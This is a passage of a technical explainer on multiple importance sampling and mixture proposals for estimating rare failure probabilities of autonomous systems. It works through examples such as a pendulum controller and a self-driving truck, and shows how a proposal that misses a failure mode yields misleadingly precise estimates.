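# Multiple importance sampling and mixture proposals for estimating failure probabilities with several failure modes

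## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Multiple importance sampling is a statistical method that combines random samples from several distributions into a single estimate. In safety testing, it can be used to estimate the total probability that a system such as a self-driving truck or an aircraft collision-avoidance system will fail. These systems may fail only once in many thousands or millions of runs, and in more than one way. Developers test them in a simulator because tests on real roads or in real airspace are slow and dangerous, but ordinary random testing in a simulator can still run for weeks without a single failure. Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for this change. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) traces the idea to 1950, when physicists used it to estimate the probability that nuclear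 particles would get through a shield.

### The system, its disturbances and its failures

A small example is the inverted pendulum that Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) simulate for 20 time steps in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. A rule-based controller is designed to keep the pendulum upright while random torques push on it. A run counts as a failure if the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees from vertical.

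The controller together with its simulator is the system under test. The random inputs to the simulation are disturbances. For the pendulum, a disturbance x is the whole list of 20 torques in one run; for other systems it might hold sensor noise, gusts of wind or the moves of other drivers. The nominal distribution, with density p(x), describes how often each disturbance should turn up in real operation, and engineers build it from recorded data or expert judgement. Some disturbances make the system fail. Together they form the failure region F, and the failure probability μ is the share of the nominal distribution that lies inside it:

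μ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx,

where I(x) equals 1 when x lies in F and 0 otherwise. For the pendulum, μ is about 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, or one run in 51,000.

A failure probability is meaningful only relative to a nominal distribution, which testers have some freedom to choose. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to the position at which the truck perceives a nearby vehicle. They chose a Gaussian whose spread grows with distance, rather than measuring a real sensor's noise, and treated it as the worst noise that a safety specification would allow. A failure probability under that distribution would describe a truck whose sensors only just meet the specification, and a truck with better sensors should do at least as well.

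### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures happen

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by the task they perform. Falsification looks for any disturbance in F and stops when it finds one. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the disturbance in F with the highest nominal density p(x). Failure probability estimation computes μ. The survey matches optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning to the first two tasks and importance sampling to the third.

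Estimating μ is easy to confuse with searching for failures, because both produce failures. A search only has to return one point, but an estimate of μ has to account for the whole of F. Even the most likely failure does not determine μ, because probability is density multiplied by volume. A cluster of failures with ten times the probability density of another but a hundredth of the volume contributes a tenth as much to μ.

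Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of a truck with nominal noise, which took 26 hours and 14 minutes and produced no collision. They then tried two algorithms that learn to produce harmful noise. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely route to a collision, caused one in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to draw a varied set of failures, caused one in 3.1%. Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would collide in operation, because both were measured under noise that an algorithm had learned to make harmful. Adaptive stress testing had the higher collision rate, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern, and the noise that caused them was on average far less probable under the nominal distribution than the noise that the diffusion model found.

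### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw n disturbances from the nominal distribution, simulate each one and report the fraction that fail. This is plain Monte Carlo. Each run is in effect the toss of a very lopsided coin, so I(x) has mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, and dividing that by μ gives the relative standard error:

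√(μ(1 − μ)/n) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ).

The last step holds because 1 − μ is almost exactly 1 when failures are rare.

The product nμ is the number of failures that the tester should expect to see. Precision therefore depends on how many failures turn up, and an error of 10% takes about 100 of them, however rare they are. If the failure probability is one in a million, the number of runs is

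n ≈ 1/(0.1² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁸,

or one hundred million. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, does the same sum for one in a billion and arrives at 10¹¹. Halving the error multiplies any of these figures by four.

Each truck simulation took about 47 seconds. A hundred million runs would therefore take 150 years on one machine, or about eight weeks on a thousand machines, and would cost about $1.6 million at the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues quote for a cloud machine. Their 2,000 runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety on their own, because a truck that collided in one of every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a one-in-seven chance of completing 2,000 without a collision.

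The pendulum results provide a check on the formula. Delecki and colleagues repeated plain Monte Carlo ten times, with 50,000 runs in each trial. The expected number of failures per trial is 0.98, so the formula predicts a relative standard error of 101%. They report a spread of 99% across the trials. More than a third of such trials should produce no failures and return an estimate of zero.

### The importance sampling estimate

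In importance sampling the tester picks another distribution, the proposal q(x), under which failures happen often, and draws disturbances from it in place of the nominal one. Failures then turn up too often. To correct for this, the tester counts each failure by its importance weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the proposal produces some disturbance a thousand times as often as real operation would, a failure from that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The justification is a single line of algebra, in which one multiplies and divides by q(x):

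μ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is the mean of I(x)w(x) when x comes from q, so an ordinary average over the test runs estimates it:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with x₁, …, xₙ drawn from q.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test is exactly μ, if the proposal q is positive wherever failure has positive nominal density. This requirement is called the coverage condition. Draws from q land only where q(x) is positive, so the expected value of one term is the integral of I(x)w(x)q(x) over that set. There q(x) cancels, which leaves the integral of I(x)p(x) over the same set, and this equals μ when the coverage condition holds. The proposal can be zero on safe disturbances because they contribute nothing to μ. If it is zero on some part of the failure region, the estimate is too low on average by exactly the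 nominal probability of that part, and extra runs do not reduce this bias.

The tester can compute a run's weight without knowing how the controller works. The probabilities that describe the controller, the sensors and the physics appear in both the nominal and the proposal density of the run, and Delecki and colleagues show that they cancel in the weight, leaving only the densities of the disturbances. The system can therefore be a black box that the tester can run but not inspect.

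Many accounts of importance sampling use self-normalised weights, which divide each weight by the sum of all the weights so that any unknown constant in p or q cancels. This introduces a bias that shrinks as n grows, and it requires q to be positive wherever p is, even where nothing fails. Bayesian statisticians need these weights because they can often compute the density of interest only up to a constant. Safety testers specify the nominal density themselves and know it in full, so they can keep the unbiased estimate. They would also lose precision by switching. Owen shows that the best possible proposal for self-normalised weights puts only half its draws in the failure region. It follows from the same analysis that, for a rare event and a large sample, the relative standard error cannot fall below about 2/√n, a lower limit that the ordinary estimate does not have.

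### Variance and the ideal proposal

An unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies wildly from one test to the next. The variance of μ̂ is σ²/n, where

σ² = ∫ (I(x)p(x) − μq(x))² / q(x) dx = ∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx − μ².

The numerator in the first form is small when q(x) is nearly proportional to I(x)p(x). The denominator can make σ² large, or even infinite, where q(x) is close to zero and p(x) is not. A failure there is unlikely to appear in the test, but carries a very large weight if it does.

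A third way of writing the variance makes the saving easier to see. Restrict the nominal distribution to F and rescale it to total one; the result is the failure distribution. Let W be the average importance weight over the failure distribution. The integral of p²/q over F is then μW, and the relative standard error becomes

√((W/μ − 1)/n).

If the proposal is the nominal distribution, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to plain Monte Carlo. A good proposal makes failures common, which lowers W towards μ.

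Suppose a system fails whenever a single disturbance with a standard normal distribution exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. If the proposal is the same distribution shifted to have mean 4.75, half of the runs fail. The relative standard error of the importance sampling estimate is then about 2.3/√n, so reaching 10% takes around 540 runs, compared with a hundred million for plain Monte Carlo.

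In real problems, x usually has many parts, and it is not obvious which of them the proposal should change. Owen gives an example from project planning, in which ten software tasks have random lengths, the project takes about 18 days on average, and the goal is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Owen's first proposal made every task four times as long on average, but one of the 10,000 runs carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole set was worth about as much as five equally weighted runs. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain in which any delay holds up the entire project. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of about 1% of that. The variance was about 1,200 times smaller than plain Monte Carlo would have given.

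The best proposal of all is the failure distribution:

q*(x) = I(x)p(x)/μ.

Every draw from the failure distribution q* is a failure, and every weight is p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so the variance is zero and a single run would give the exact answer. Corso and colleagues give two reasons why testers cannot use q* directly. First, its density contains μ, which the tester is trying to find, so the tester cannot compute the weights. Second, the simulator is a black box, so the only way to learn whether a disturbance belongs to F is to simulate it. A tester could sample from q* by running nominal tests and keeping only the failures, but each draw would take 1/μ runs on average, and importance sampling was meant to avoid needing that many runs.

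The tester still has to approximate the failure distribution with a proposal that has a computable density and puts its draws in roughly the same places. Delecki and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since fitting such a proposal requires a supply of failures, which in turn requires a good proposal. The shape of the failure distribution also matters, and for the pendulum it has two separate parts, one for falls to the left and one for falls to the right.

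## What makes a failure region have several modes

The pendulum's failures form two clusters, one where the random torques push mostly left and one where they push mostly right, with almost no failures in between. Each cluster is a failure mode, a separate concentration of probability in the failure distribution.

Writers on reliability also use "mode" in other ways. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) use it for the most likely points on the failure region's boundary. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), they use it for separated pieces of the region. Warner and colleagues use it for the main patterns that a principal component analysis finds in their failing truck runs. These definitions often pick out the same failures, but not always, and a tester who relies on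 the wrong one can miss most of the failure probability μ.

### A definition based on a random walk

*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) defines a concentration of failures by whether a random walk gets stuck in it. The walk starts at a failure, and each step proposes a small random change to the current disturbance x, giving x′. The walk rejects x′ if it is safe and otherwise accepts it with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)). Over a very long time, the walk visits each part of F in proportion to its nominal probability, so its positions are draws from the failure distribution. Over a shorter time, it may never leave the part where it started.

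Kinnear and DiazDelaO state this informally. One way to make it exact is to take a part A of the failure region and write e(A) for the probability that the next step leaves it:

e(A) = P(xₜ₊₁ ∉ A | xₜ ∈ A), with xₜ drawn from the failure distribution.

To find the failure modes, we divide F into parts whose escape probabilities are all below a small limit, and keep dividing until no further split meets the limit. The tester chooses the limit and the step length. For standard normal disturbances, a limit of one in a thousand and steps of about one standard deviation are reasonable. Much longer steps would jump between distant clusters, and much shorter ones would make almost any region look like a mode.

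Every failure now belongs to exactly one mode. If the modes are A₁, …, A_K, then mode k contributes

μₖ = ∫ p(x) dx over Aₖ,

and these contributions add up to μ. The fraction μₖ/μ is the mode's share of the failure probability, and it is also the fraction of μ that an estimate loses if its proposal never reaches that mode.

### Pieces, points, scores and names

A connected failure region can have two modes. An example in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) has two standard normal disturbances and fails when

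x₂ ≥ 5 − 0.5(x₁ − 0.1)².

The safe disturbances lie under an arch. The failures lie above it and on both sides, and form one connected region with total probability 3.02 × 10⁻³. The failure nearest the origin is at (−2.74, 0.97) on the left side and at (2.92, 1.04) on the right. Any path through the failure region from one side to the other must pass over the top of the arch, where the nominal density is less than 1/2000 of its value at either of these points. The walk hardly ever crosses, so the two sides are separate modes.

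A failure region in separate pieces can also have only one mode. Suppose a system with one standard normal disturbance fails above 4, except for a narrow safe gap between 4.50 and 4.51. The failure region has two pieces, and the outer one accounts for about a tenth of the failure probability. The walk steps over the gap easily, so there is only one mode.

Structural engineers call the most likely failure the design point. Under a standard normal distribution, it is the failure closest to the origin. For the arch, each mode has its own local design point, which may be why people so often confuse modes with design points. In high dimensions, a design point can be very unlike the failures around it. If a system has 100 standard normal disturbances and fails when the first exceeds 4, its design point has a 4 in the first position and zeros everywhere else. The other 99 disturbances vary freely,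 so a typical failure lies about ten standard deviations from that point.

Many search methods are guided by a severity score g(x), which measures how far a run stayed from failing. Lower scores are worse, and a run fails when its score is zero or lower. Corso and colleagues give the closest distance between two aircraft as a common basis for such a score. They also describe robustness, a margin computed from a formal statement of the safety requirement. A local minimum of the score can be a near miss that every small change makes safer. A mode also need not contain a local minimum. For example, if the score is 4 − x, runs fail once x reaches 4, and the score keeps falling as x increases further.

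The score also depends on arbitrary choices that leave the modes unchanged. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, considers a system that fails when x₁ > 5 or x₂ < −4. One possible score is the smaller of 5 − x₁ and 4 + x₂. At the origin 4 + x₂ is smaller, so a search that starts there and follows the steepest descent arrives at (0, −4). If an engineer measures 4 + x₂ in units a tenth of the size, the score becomes the smaller of 5 − x₁ and 10(4 + x₂), and the same search arrives at (5, 0), in a mode with less than 1% of the failure probability.

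Engineers' labels for failures don't always match the modes of the failure region. *SC3-Eval* (2026) labels each failed robot run by the first of three criteria that the robot violates: following the instruction, lifting the object, and placing it. Such labels are useful for repairs, but a single label such as "the pendulum fell over" can cover two modes. Two labels can also cover one mode, as when an engineer calls a slow collision a scrape and a fast one a crash, even though a gradual increase in the same sensor error turns one into the other.

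### A ring that one Gaussian fits badly

A region with a single mode can still be hard to match with a simple proposal. Suppose that two standard normal disturbances cause a failure when their distance from the origin is between 3.5 and 4.5. The failure region is a ring, or annulus. The probability that the distance exceeds r is exp(−r²/2), so

μ = exp(−3.5²/2) − exp(−4.5²/2) ≈ 2.15 × 10⁻³.

Every one of the infinitely many points on the inner edge is a design point, but there is only one mode because the walk can travel all the way round without crossing a region of low probability.

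A common way to fit a Gaussian proposal is to give it the mean and covariance of the failure distribution. For the ring, the mean is the origin and the standard deviation is 2.66 in each direction. This Gaussian peaks in the middle of the hole, where nothing fails. About 58% of its draws land in the hole and 24% land beyond the outer edge, which leaves 18% on the ring. It still needs only about 840 runs for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 46,500 for plain Monte Carlo. A narrower Gaussian on one part of the ring would waste fewer runs but leave the opposite side almost untested. Several Gaussians spaced around the ring would fit much better, so a good proposal can need more components than there are modes.

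### Why controllers fail in separate ways

Symmetry is one cause of multiple modes. If a controller treats left and right alike, reversing every torque turns a fall to the left into an equally probable fall to the right, and each direction accounts for exactly half of μ. The two modes are separate because of the runs between them; symmetry alone would not separate them, since the ring is symmetric too. If the torques change gradually from those of a left fall to those of a right fall, the pendulum's final angle also changes gradually, so some run in between must end with the pendulum upright. That run is either safe or one in which an enormous push returned the pendulum to upright after it had already leaned too far. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) tests a version with a neural network controller, in which the motor cannot recover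 from a lean of more than about 29 degrees. A trained network need not be perfectly symmetric, so its two modes may have unequal shares.

Switching decisions have a similar effect. A collision-avoidance system that chooses between climbing and descending can cause a collision if sensor noise makes it climb just as the other aircraft climbs, or descend just as the other aircraft descends. If only the noise or only the other aircraft's manoeuvre changes, the two aircraft move apart, so safe runs separate the two kinds of collision. A controller that makes k such choices in one run has up to 2ᵏ sequences of decisions, and each dangerous sequence can produce its own mode. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) tests a driving policy that changes its commanded speed according to the time left before a collision with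 a turning car. Noise in the observed position and speed of that car can therefore change the policy's decision.

Most controllers also have to meet several safety requirements, and breaking any one of them counts as a failure. If requirement k has the score gₖ(x), the score for the whole system is

g(x) = min{g₁(x), …, g_K(x)},

and F is the union of the regions where the individual requirements fail. Structural engineers call this a series system. Two requirements do not always give two modes, because the same disturbances may break both. A single requirement can also have several modes. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give an example with two standard normal disturbances that fails when the size of their product reaches 12. It has four equal modes, one for each combination of signs, and a total failure probability of 1.33 ×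 10⁻⁶.

Finally, some disturbances are discrete choices, such as whether another driver turns left or goes straight. No gradual change leads from one choice to the other, so failures under different choices often form separate modes. Suppose a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a driver who turns left, and in one of every million with a driver who goes straight. If 1% of drivers turn left, these encounters contribute 10⁻⁵ to μ and all the others contribute about 10⁻⁶, so left turns account for 91% of the failure probability.

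### Relaxing the failure threshold

Many methods begin with an easier event than failure. They count every run with a score below some positive threshold c, and then lower c to zero in steps. Modes that are far apart when c is zero may be connected when c is larger.

Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, gives a system with two standard normal disturbances that shows how this happens. Let s be the position along the diagonal on which the two disturbances are equal, and t the position across it. The score is

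g = min{0.6 + 0.05t² − 0.1s, 5 + s}.

The first number is at most c when s ≥ 6 − 10c + 0.5t², and the second is at most c when s ≤ −5 + c. The two regions move at very different speeds as the threshold falls:

| Threshold c | First region begins at s = | Second region begins at s = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | −4.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −4.8 |
| 0 | 6 | −5 |

At c = 1 the regions touch, and below that a gap separates them. The first region contains the most likely failure point until c falls to 1/9, when that point jumps to the other side of the origin. At c = 0 the second region accounts for about 99.9% of μ. Breitung applied subset simulation, which keeps the samples with the lowest scores, generates new samples near them and repeats this as the threshold falls. The samples stayed in the first region to the end, because none were near the second by the time it became more likely.

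Another way to relax the condition is to penalise safe runs instead of excluding them. Delecki and colleagues do this for a standard normal disturbance that causes failure beyond 5 in either direction. They multiply the nominal density by a Gaussian function of the distance to failure, with variance ε. The density halfway between the two modes, relative to its peaks, is then

exp(−12.5/(ε(1 + ε))).

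With ε = 10 this is 0.89, and the modes have nearly merged. With ε = 0.1, the top of the range that Delecki and colleagues found to work well, it is about 10⁻⁴⁹. The smoothing gives a search algorithm a slope to follow towards failure, but a random walk would still not cross between the modes.

### Share, severity and ease of finding

A mode's share of μ doesn't depend on how severe its failures are. If a car has nine slow collisions and one fast collision in every million trips, the slow ones account for 90% of μ, although the fast ones may do more harm. To account for harm, testers need to estimate the expected harm or a separate probability for each kind of outcome.

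The share also does not determine how easily a search will find the mode. Breitung constructed a system to demonstrate this, and Kanjilal and Bect ran subset simulation on it 10,000 times. The system fails when x₁ ≥ 4, which accounts for 99.1% of μ, or when x₂ ≥ 5, which accounts for the rest. The score drops steeply as x₂ rises from zero to 2, then slowly. It hardly changes as x₁ rises until x₁ reaches 3.5, just short of failure. Samples with a high x₂ therefore appear closer to failure early on, and the method concentrates on the mode with less than 1% of the probability.

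With 500 samples at each threshold, most runs grossly underestimated μ, and a typical error was a factor of nearly 80. The average over all 10,000 runs was still 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the reference value of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, so the minority of runs that kept the likely mode must have overestimated μ by enough to make up for the rest. A tester who can do only one run will therefore most likely get a gross underestimate, even though the average is accurate.

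A single run can miss some modes even when all the modes are equal. Breitung ran subset simulation 50 times on a system with four equal modes of the kind described above. Nine runs found all four modes, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found only one. Breitung expected the missing modes to make the estimates too low. Kanjilal and Bect did not find this in their own version, where the average estimate with 500 samples per threshold was 1.52 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the reference value. Subset simulation multiplies together the fractions of samples that pass each threshold. These fractions are the same in all four modes, so samples in one mode can replace those missing from another. This works only when the modes are alike, and the tester still does not learn about some of the ways the system fails.

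### Why a search for one extreme returns one mode

A search for the most likely failure returns a single point, which lies in one mode. Corso and colleagues describe an objective that equals the severity score while a run is safe and −p(x) once it fails. A search that minimises this objective first looks for any failure and then for more probable ones. It ignores a second mode with a slightly less probable peak, even if that mode is broader and has a larger share of the failure probability. A search for the most severe failure also ignores other modes, and it may settle on disturbances that would almost never occur.

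Searches that keep a population of samples have the same problem, because small differences accumulate. Suppose a search multiplies the number of samples in each mode by the mode's objective value in every round, and this value is 10% higher in one mode than in another. After 50 rounds, the first mode has 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as many samples as the second. Even when the modes have equal values, chance can remove the last sample from one of them, leaving none nearby from which to rediscover it. Losing a mode in either way is called mode collapse. In their paper on diffusion models, Delecki and colleagues illustrate it with a toy system whose failures lie in two mirror-image corners, and report that methods based on learned optimisation tend to lose one of the corners.

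An alternative to searching for the best failure is to sample failures in proportion to their probability. *RADIUM* (2024) draws disturbances from a density that combines their nominal probability with the severity of their effects, and finds more varied failures than optimisation does. Sampling can still miss modes. Warner and colleagues, who trained a diffusion model to sample failures of the truck, list preventing mode collapse as future work. A random walk on the failure distribution would eventually visit every mode in the right proportion, but a mode is by definition a region that the walk rarely leaves. For the neural-network pendulum, Delecki and colleagues ran ten walks from different starting points because a single walk might have found only falls to the left.

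## What happens when a single proposal misses a mode

A system with one disturbance can show the problem. Suppose the disturbance x has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when x is above 3 or below −3.5. The right mode has probability 0.001350 and the left mode 0.000233, so the failure probability μ is 0.001583, and the left mode accounts for 14.7% of it. We can calculate these values from the normal distribution without simulation, so we can compare every estimate with the true value.

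Suppose the tester knows only about the right mode and draws disturbances from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The importance weight is

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = exp(4.5 − 3x).

The variance of one run is the second moment, ∫_F p(x)²/q(x) dx, minus μ². Completing the square in the exponent gives

p(x)²/q(x) = p(x)w(x) = e⁹ · (1/√(2π)) exp(−(x + 3)²/2),

so the second moment is e⁹, or 8,103, times the probability that a normal variable with mean −3 lands in the failure region. The two modes contribute very different amounts:

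| | Right mode | Left mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.001350 | 0.000233 |
| Chance that one draw lands there | 0.5 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Weight at the boundary | 0.011 | 3.27 million |
| Contribution to the second moment | 0.0000080 | 2,500 |

For plain Monte Carlo, the second moment equals the total failure probability, μ = 0.00158. The shifted proposal's variance is therefore about 1.6 million times that of plain Monte Carlo. To reach a relative standard error of 10%, the shifted proposal needs 100 billion runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs about 63,000.

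In 10,000 runs, the chance that at least one lands in the left mode is one in 2.5 million, so a tester will almost certainly not notice the problem. About 5,000 runs fail, all on the right, and the tester typically reports a failure probability of 0.00135 with a standard error of 0.000025, or 1.8% of the estimate. The true value is more than nine standard errors higher.

The estimate is still unbiased because the proposal is positive everywhere. Very rarely, a run lands in the left mode. Its weight is at least 3.27 million, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated probability of at least 327. The average over all possible tests equals μ only because these impossibly large estimates make up for the usual shortfall.

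With 10,000 runs of plain Monte Carlo, the tester would expect about 16 failures, two of them on the left, and would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one on the left. The standard error would be 25%, so the shifted proposal's usual estimate, which is 15% too low, is closer to the truth than a typical plain Monte Carlo estimate. The shifted proposal's serious fault is that its reported error of 1.8% is much smaller than the actual error of 15%.

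### Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples

Large deviations theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink as the events become more extreme. Its standard recommendation is a proposal centred on the most likely failure. The tester can construct this proposal by exponential tilting, which means multiplying the nominal density by exp(θx), rescaling the result to integrate to one, and choosing θ so that the new distribution is centred on that failure. Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean to θ and changes nothing else, so the recommended proposal for the running example is the normal centred at 3.

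Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that such proposals can do worse than no importance sampling at all. As the event becomes rarer, the variance in some of their examples shrinks more slowly than with plain Monte Carlo. In others the variance grows or is infinite. In all the examples the rare event can happen in more than one way, and Glasserman and Wang prove that giving explicit weight to the less likely ways is an efficient remedy.

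One of their examples is a sum of m independent terms. Each term is a normal variable with mean 1.5 and variance 1, minus an exponential variable with mean 1, so the average term is 0.5. The rare event is that the sum is at least 1.5m or at most −1.5m. The upper side is far more likely, so the standard proposal tilts every term towards it, and a sum that lands on the lower side gets an enormous weight. Working out the exponents shows that each extra term multiplies the second moment by about 2.4 when m is large, while the probability shrinks towards zero.

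The running example behaves the same way. If both boundaries are twice as far out, at 6 and −7, and the proposal is centred at 6, then μ falls to about 10⁻⁹ and the second moment rises from 2,500 to 7 × 10¹⁴.

Lam (2021), in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, gives a geometric condition under which one tilted proposal is enough. For normal disturbances, the whole failure region must lie beyond the line (or, in higher dimensions, the plane) that passes through the most likely failure, perpendicular to the direction from the origin. No failure then has a larger weight than the most likely one, which limits the variance. With the right mode alone, the condition holds and no weight exceeds 0.011. Including the left mode violates the condition, because that mode is on the same side of the line as the origin. When the condition fails, Lam divides the failure region into parts that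 each satisfy it with their own most likely point, called a dominating point, and combines one tilted proposal for each part.

### Why the samples give no warning

Testers usually judge an estimate by its sample variance, which they calculate from the weights of their runs. In the running example, the true variance per run is 2,500, but the typical sample variance is 0.0000062. The sample variance is usually far too small because almost all of the true variance comes from draws that happen once in 25 billion runs.

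A better statistic computed from the same runs would not reveal the missed mode. Unless a draw lands below −3.5, a second system that fails only when x is above 3 would produce the same outcomes and weights on the same 10,000 draws. Any diagnostic that depends only on the runs would then give the same result for both systems. Because the estimate of 0.00135, with a standard error of 0.000025, is correct for the second system, the diagnostic would either miss the error in the first or raise a false alarm about the second. Repeating the test would help little, because a thousand repetitions would give similar wrong estimates, with only about one chance in 2,500 that any of them reached the left mode.

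This applies to the effective sample size, probably the most common diagnostic in importance sampling. It is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

and it estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single weight dominates. For a failure probability, the sums should run over the failures only. The 10,000 runs of the running example then have an effective sample size of about 2,280. Plain Monte Carlo gives every failure a weight of 1, so its effective sample size is the number of failures, about 16. By this measure, the proposal that misses a mode looks more than 140 times better than the one that finds it.

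Elvira and Martino warn that a high effective sample size does not rule out a problem, although a low one indicates one. They add that its formula rests on a series of approximations that rarely hold. Some authors use the reciprocal of the largest normalised weight instead, but this too depends only on the weights of the samples drawn.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, let the number of runs grow as the event becomes rarer. They show that when the sample is too small, the estimate approaches the probability of a smaller event, made up of the failures that this many runs can reach. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate starts too low and can only rise as the number of runs increases. In the running example, the smaller event is the right mode until the number of runs is in the billions.

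Choi and Glynn also warn against stopping a test as soon as the estimated relative error is small enough. If the tester in the running example sets the threshold at 2%, the test will end after about 8,500 runs.

### One wide proposal

The obvious remedy is to spread the draws more widely, which Elvira and Martino describe as the usual safe practice. In the running example, a normal proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 puts 16% of its draws in the right mode and 12% in the left. The second moment falls from 2,500 to 0.000042, and a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,600 runs. A much wider proposal, with a standard deviation of 10, needs only about 3,300 runs for the same error.

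The price becomes serious when the system has more disturbances. Suppose that each run has other standard normal disturbances that have no effect on failure, and that the tester widens all of them because nobody knows which ones matter. Each irrelevant disturbance multiplies the second moment by

s²/√(2s² − 1),

where s is the standard deviation of the proposal. For s = 3 this factor is 2.18. Five irrelevant disturbances raise the number of runs to about 84,000, which is more than plain Monte Carlo needs. With 19 of them, to make 20 disturbances like the pendulum's 20 torques, the figure is 4.7 billion.

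A narrower proposal avoids this problem but loses most of the benefit. With 20 disturbances, the best common standard deviation is about 1.15, and the test then takes about 34,000 runs, roughly half as many as with plain Monte Carlo. A proposal that moved only the relevant disturbance to 3 would need about 340 runs to estimate the right mode alone, however many irrelevant disturbances there were.

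### Forward and reverse divergence

Instead of choosing a width by hand, testers can let an algorithm choose the proposal from some family, such as all normal distributions, by minimising its mismatch with the failure distribution q*. A common measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, and its two directions treat a missed mode very differently:

forward: KL(q* ‖ q) = ∫ q*(x) log(q*(x)/q(x)) dx,

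reverse: KL(q ‖ q*) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/q*(x)) dx.

The forward divergence averages over failures. If the proposal almost never produces some of them, q is tiny there and the logarithm is large, so missing a mode greatly increases the divergence. The reverse divergence averages over draws from the proposal, so a mode that the proposal never samples adds nothing to it. However, the reverse divergence is infinite if the proposal can draw safe disturbances, where q* is zero.

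A proposal that copies the right mode exactly and never samples outside it has an infinite forward divergence. Its reverse divergence is only log(0.001583/0.001350) ≈ 0.16, because q exceeds q* by the same modest factor everywhere in the right mode. In general, a proposal that omits a share s of the failure probability but otherwise fits perfectly has a reverse divergence of −log(1 − s), which is only 0.69 even when the proposal misses half of μ.

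A normal proposal always produces some safe disturbances, so algorithms that minimise the reverse divergence must use a smoothed version of the failure distribution. A single normal that covered both modes would put many draws in the gap between them, where the smoothed density is still low, so these algorithms tend to fit only one mode.

The normal distribution that minimises the forward divergence has the same mean and variance as the failure distribution. In the running example, the mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 2.50. This proposal puts about 1% of its draws in the left mode and needs about 1,150 runs for a relative standard error of 10%, fewer than the wide proposal centred at zero needs.

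The difficulty is that nobody can compute the forward divergence without already knowing the failure distribution. The cross-entropy method, a widely used way of fitting proposals, estimates it from samples. As Lam explains, minimising the forward divergence is equivalent to maximising the average of log q(x) over the failure distribution. The method replaces this average with a weighted sum over the failures found so far,

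Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ) log q(xᵢ).

A mode with no samples contributes no terms to the sum, so the fit is not penalized for missing it. Suppose the tester refits the normal distribution to the failures drawn from the proposal centred at 3. With a large sample, the new mean is about 3.28 and the new standard deviation about 0.27, which makes the omission worse by leaving the left mode more than 25 standard deviations away. Refitting also makes the estimate of the right mode unreliable, because here any normal proposal with a variance below one half has tails so thin that the importance sampling estimate has infinite variance. In a pendulum test by Delecki and colleagues, the cross-entropy method captured only about half of the failure probability.

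Even the exact forward divergence understates how much a missed mode harms the estimate. LLorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, describe the chi-squared divergence as the one that arises naturally from importance sampling. It is

χ²(q* ‖ q) = ∫ q*(x)²/q(x) dx − 1,

which equals the variance of one run divided by μ². For the proposal centred at 3, the chi-squared divergence is about one billion, whereas the forward KL divergence is 4.2.

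By a common rule, importance sampling needs a number of runs proportional to the exponential of the forward KL divergence. Choi and Glynn derive a version of this rule for events that become steadily rarer. Here the exponential is only 67, but reaching the left mode even once takes 25 billion runs on average. The rule works when log(q*/q) is close to its average over most of the failure distribution. In this example it averages 1.1 in the right mode and 22 in the left, so the overall average of 4.2 is not close to the average in either mode.

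### When a missed mode barely matters

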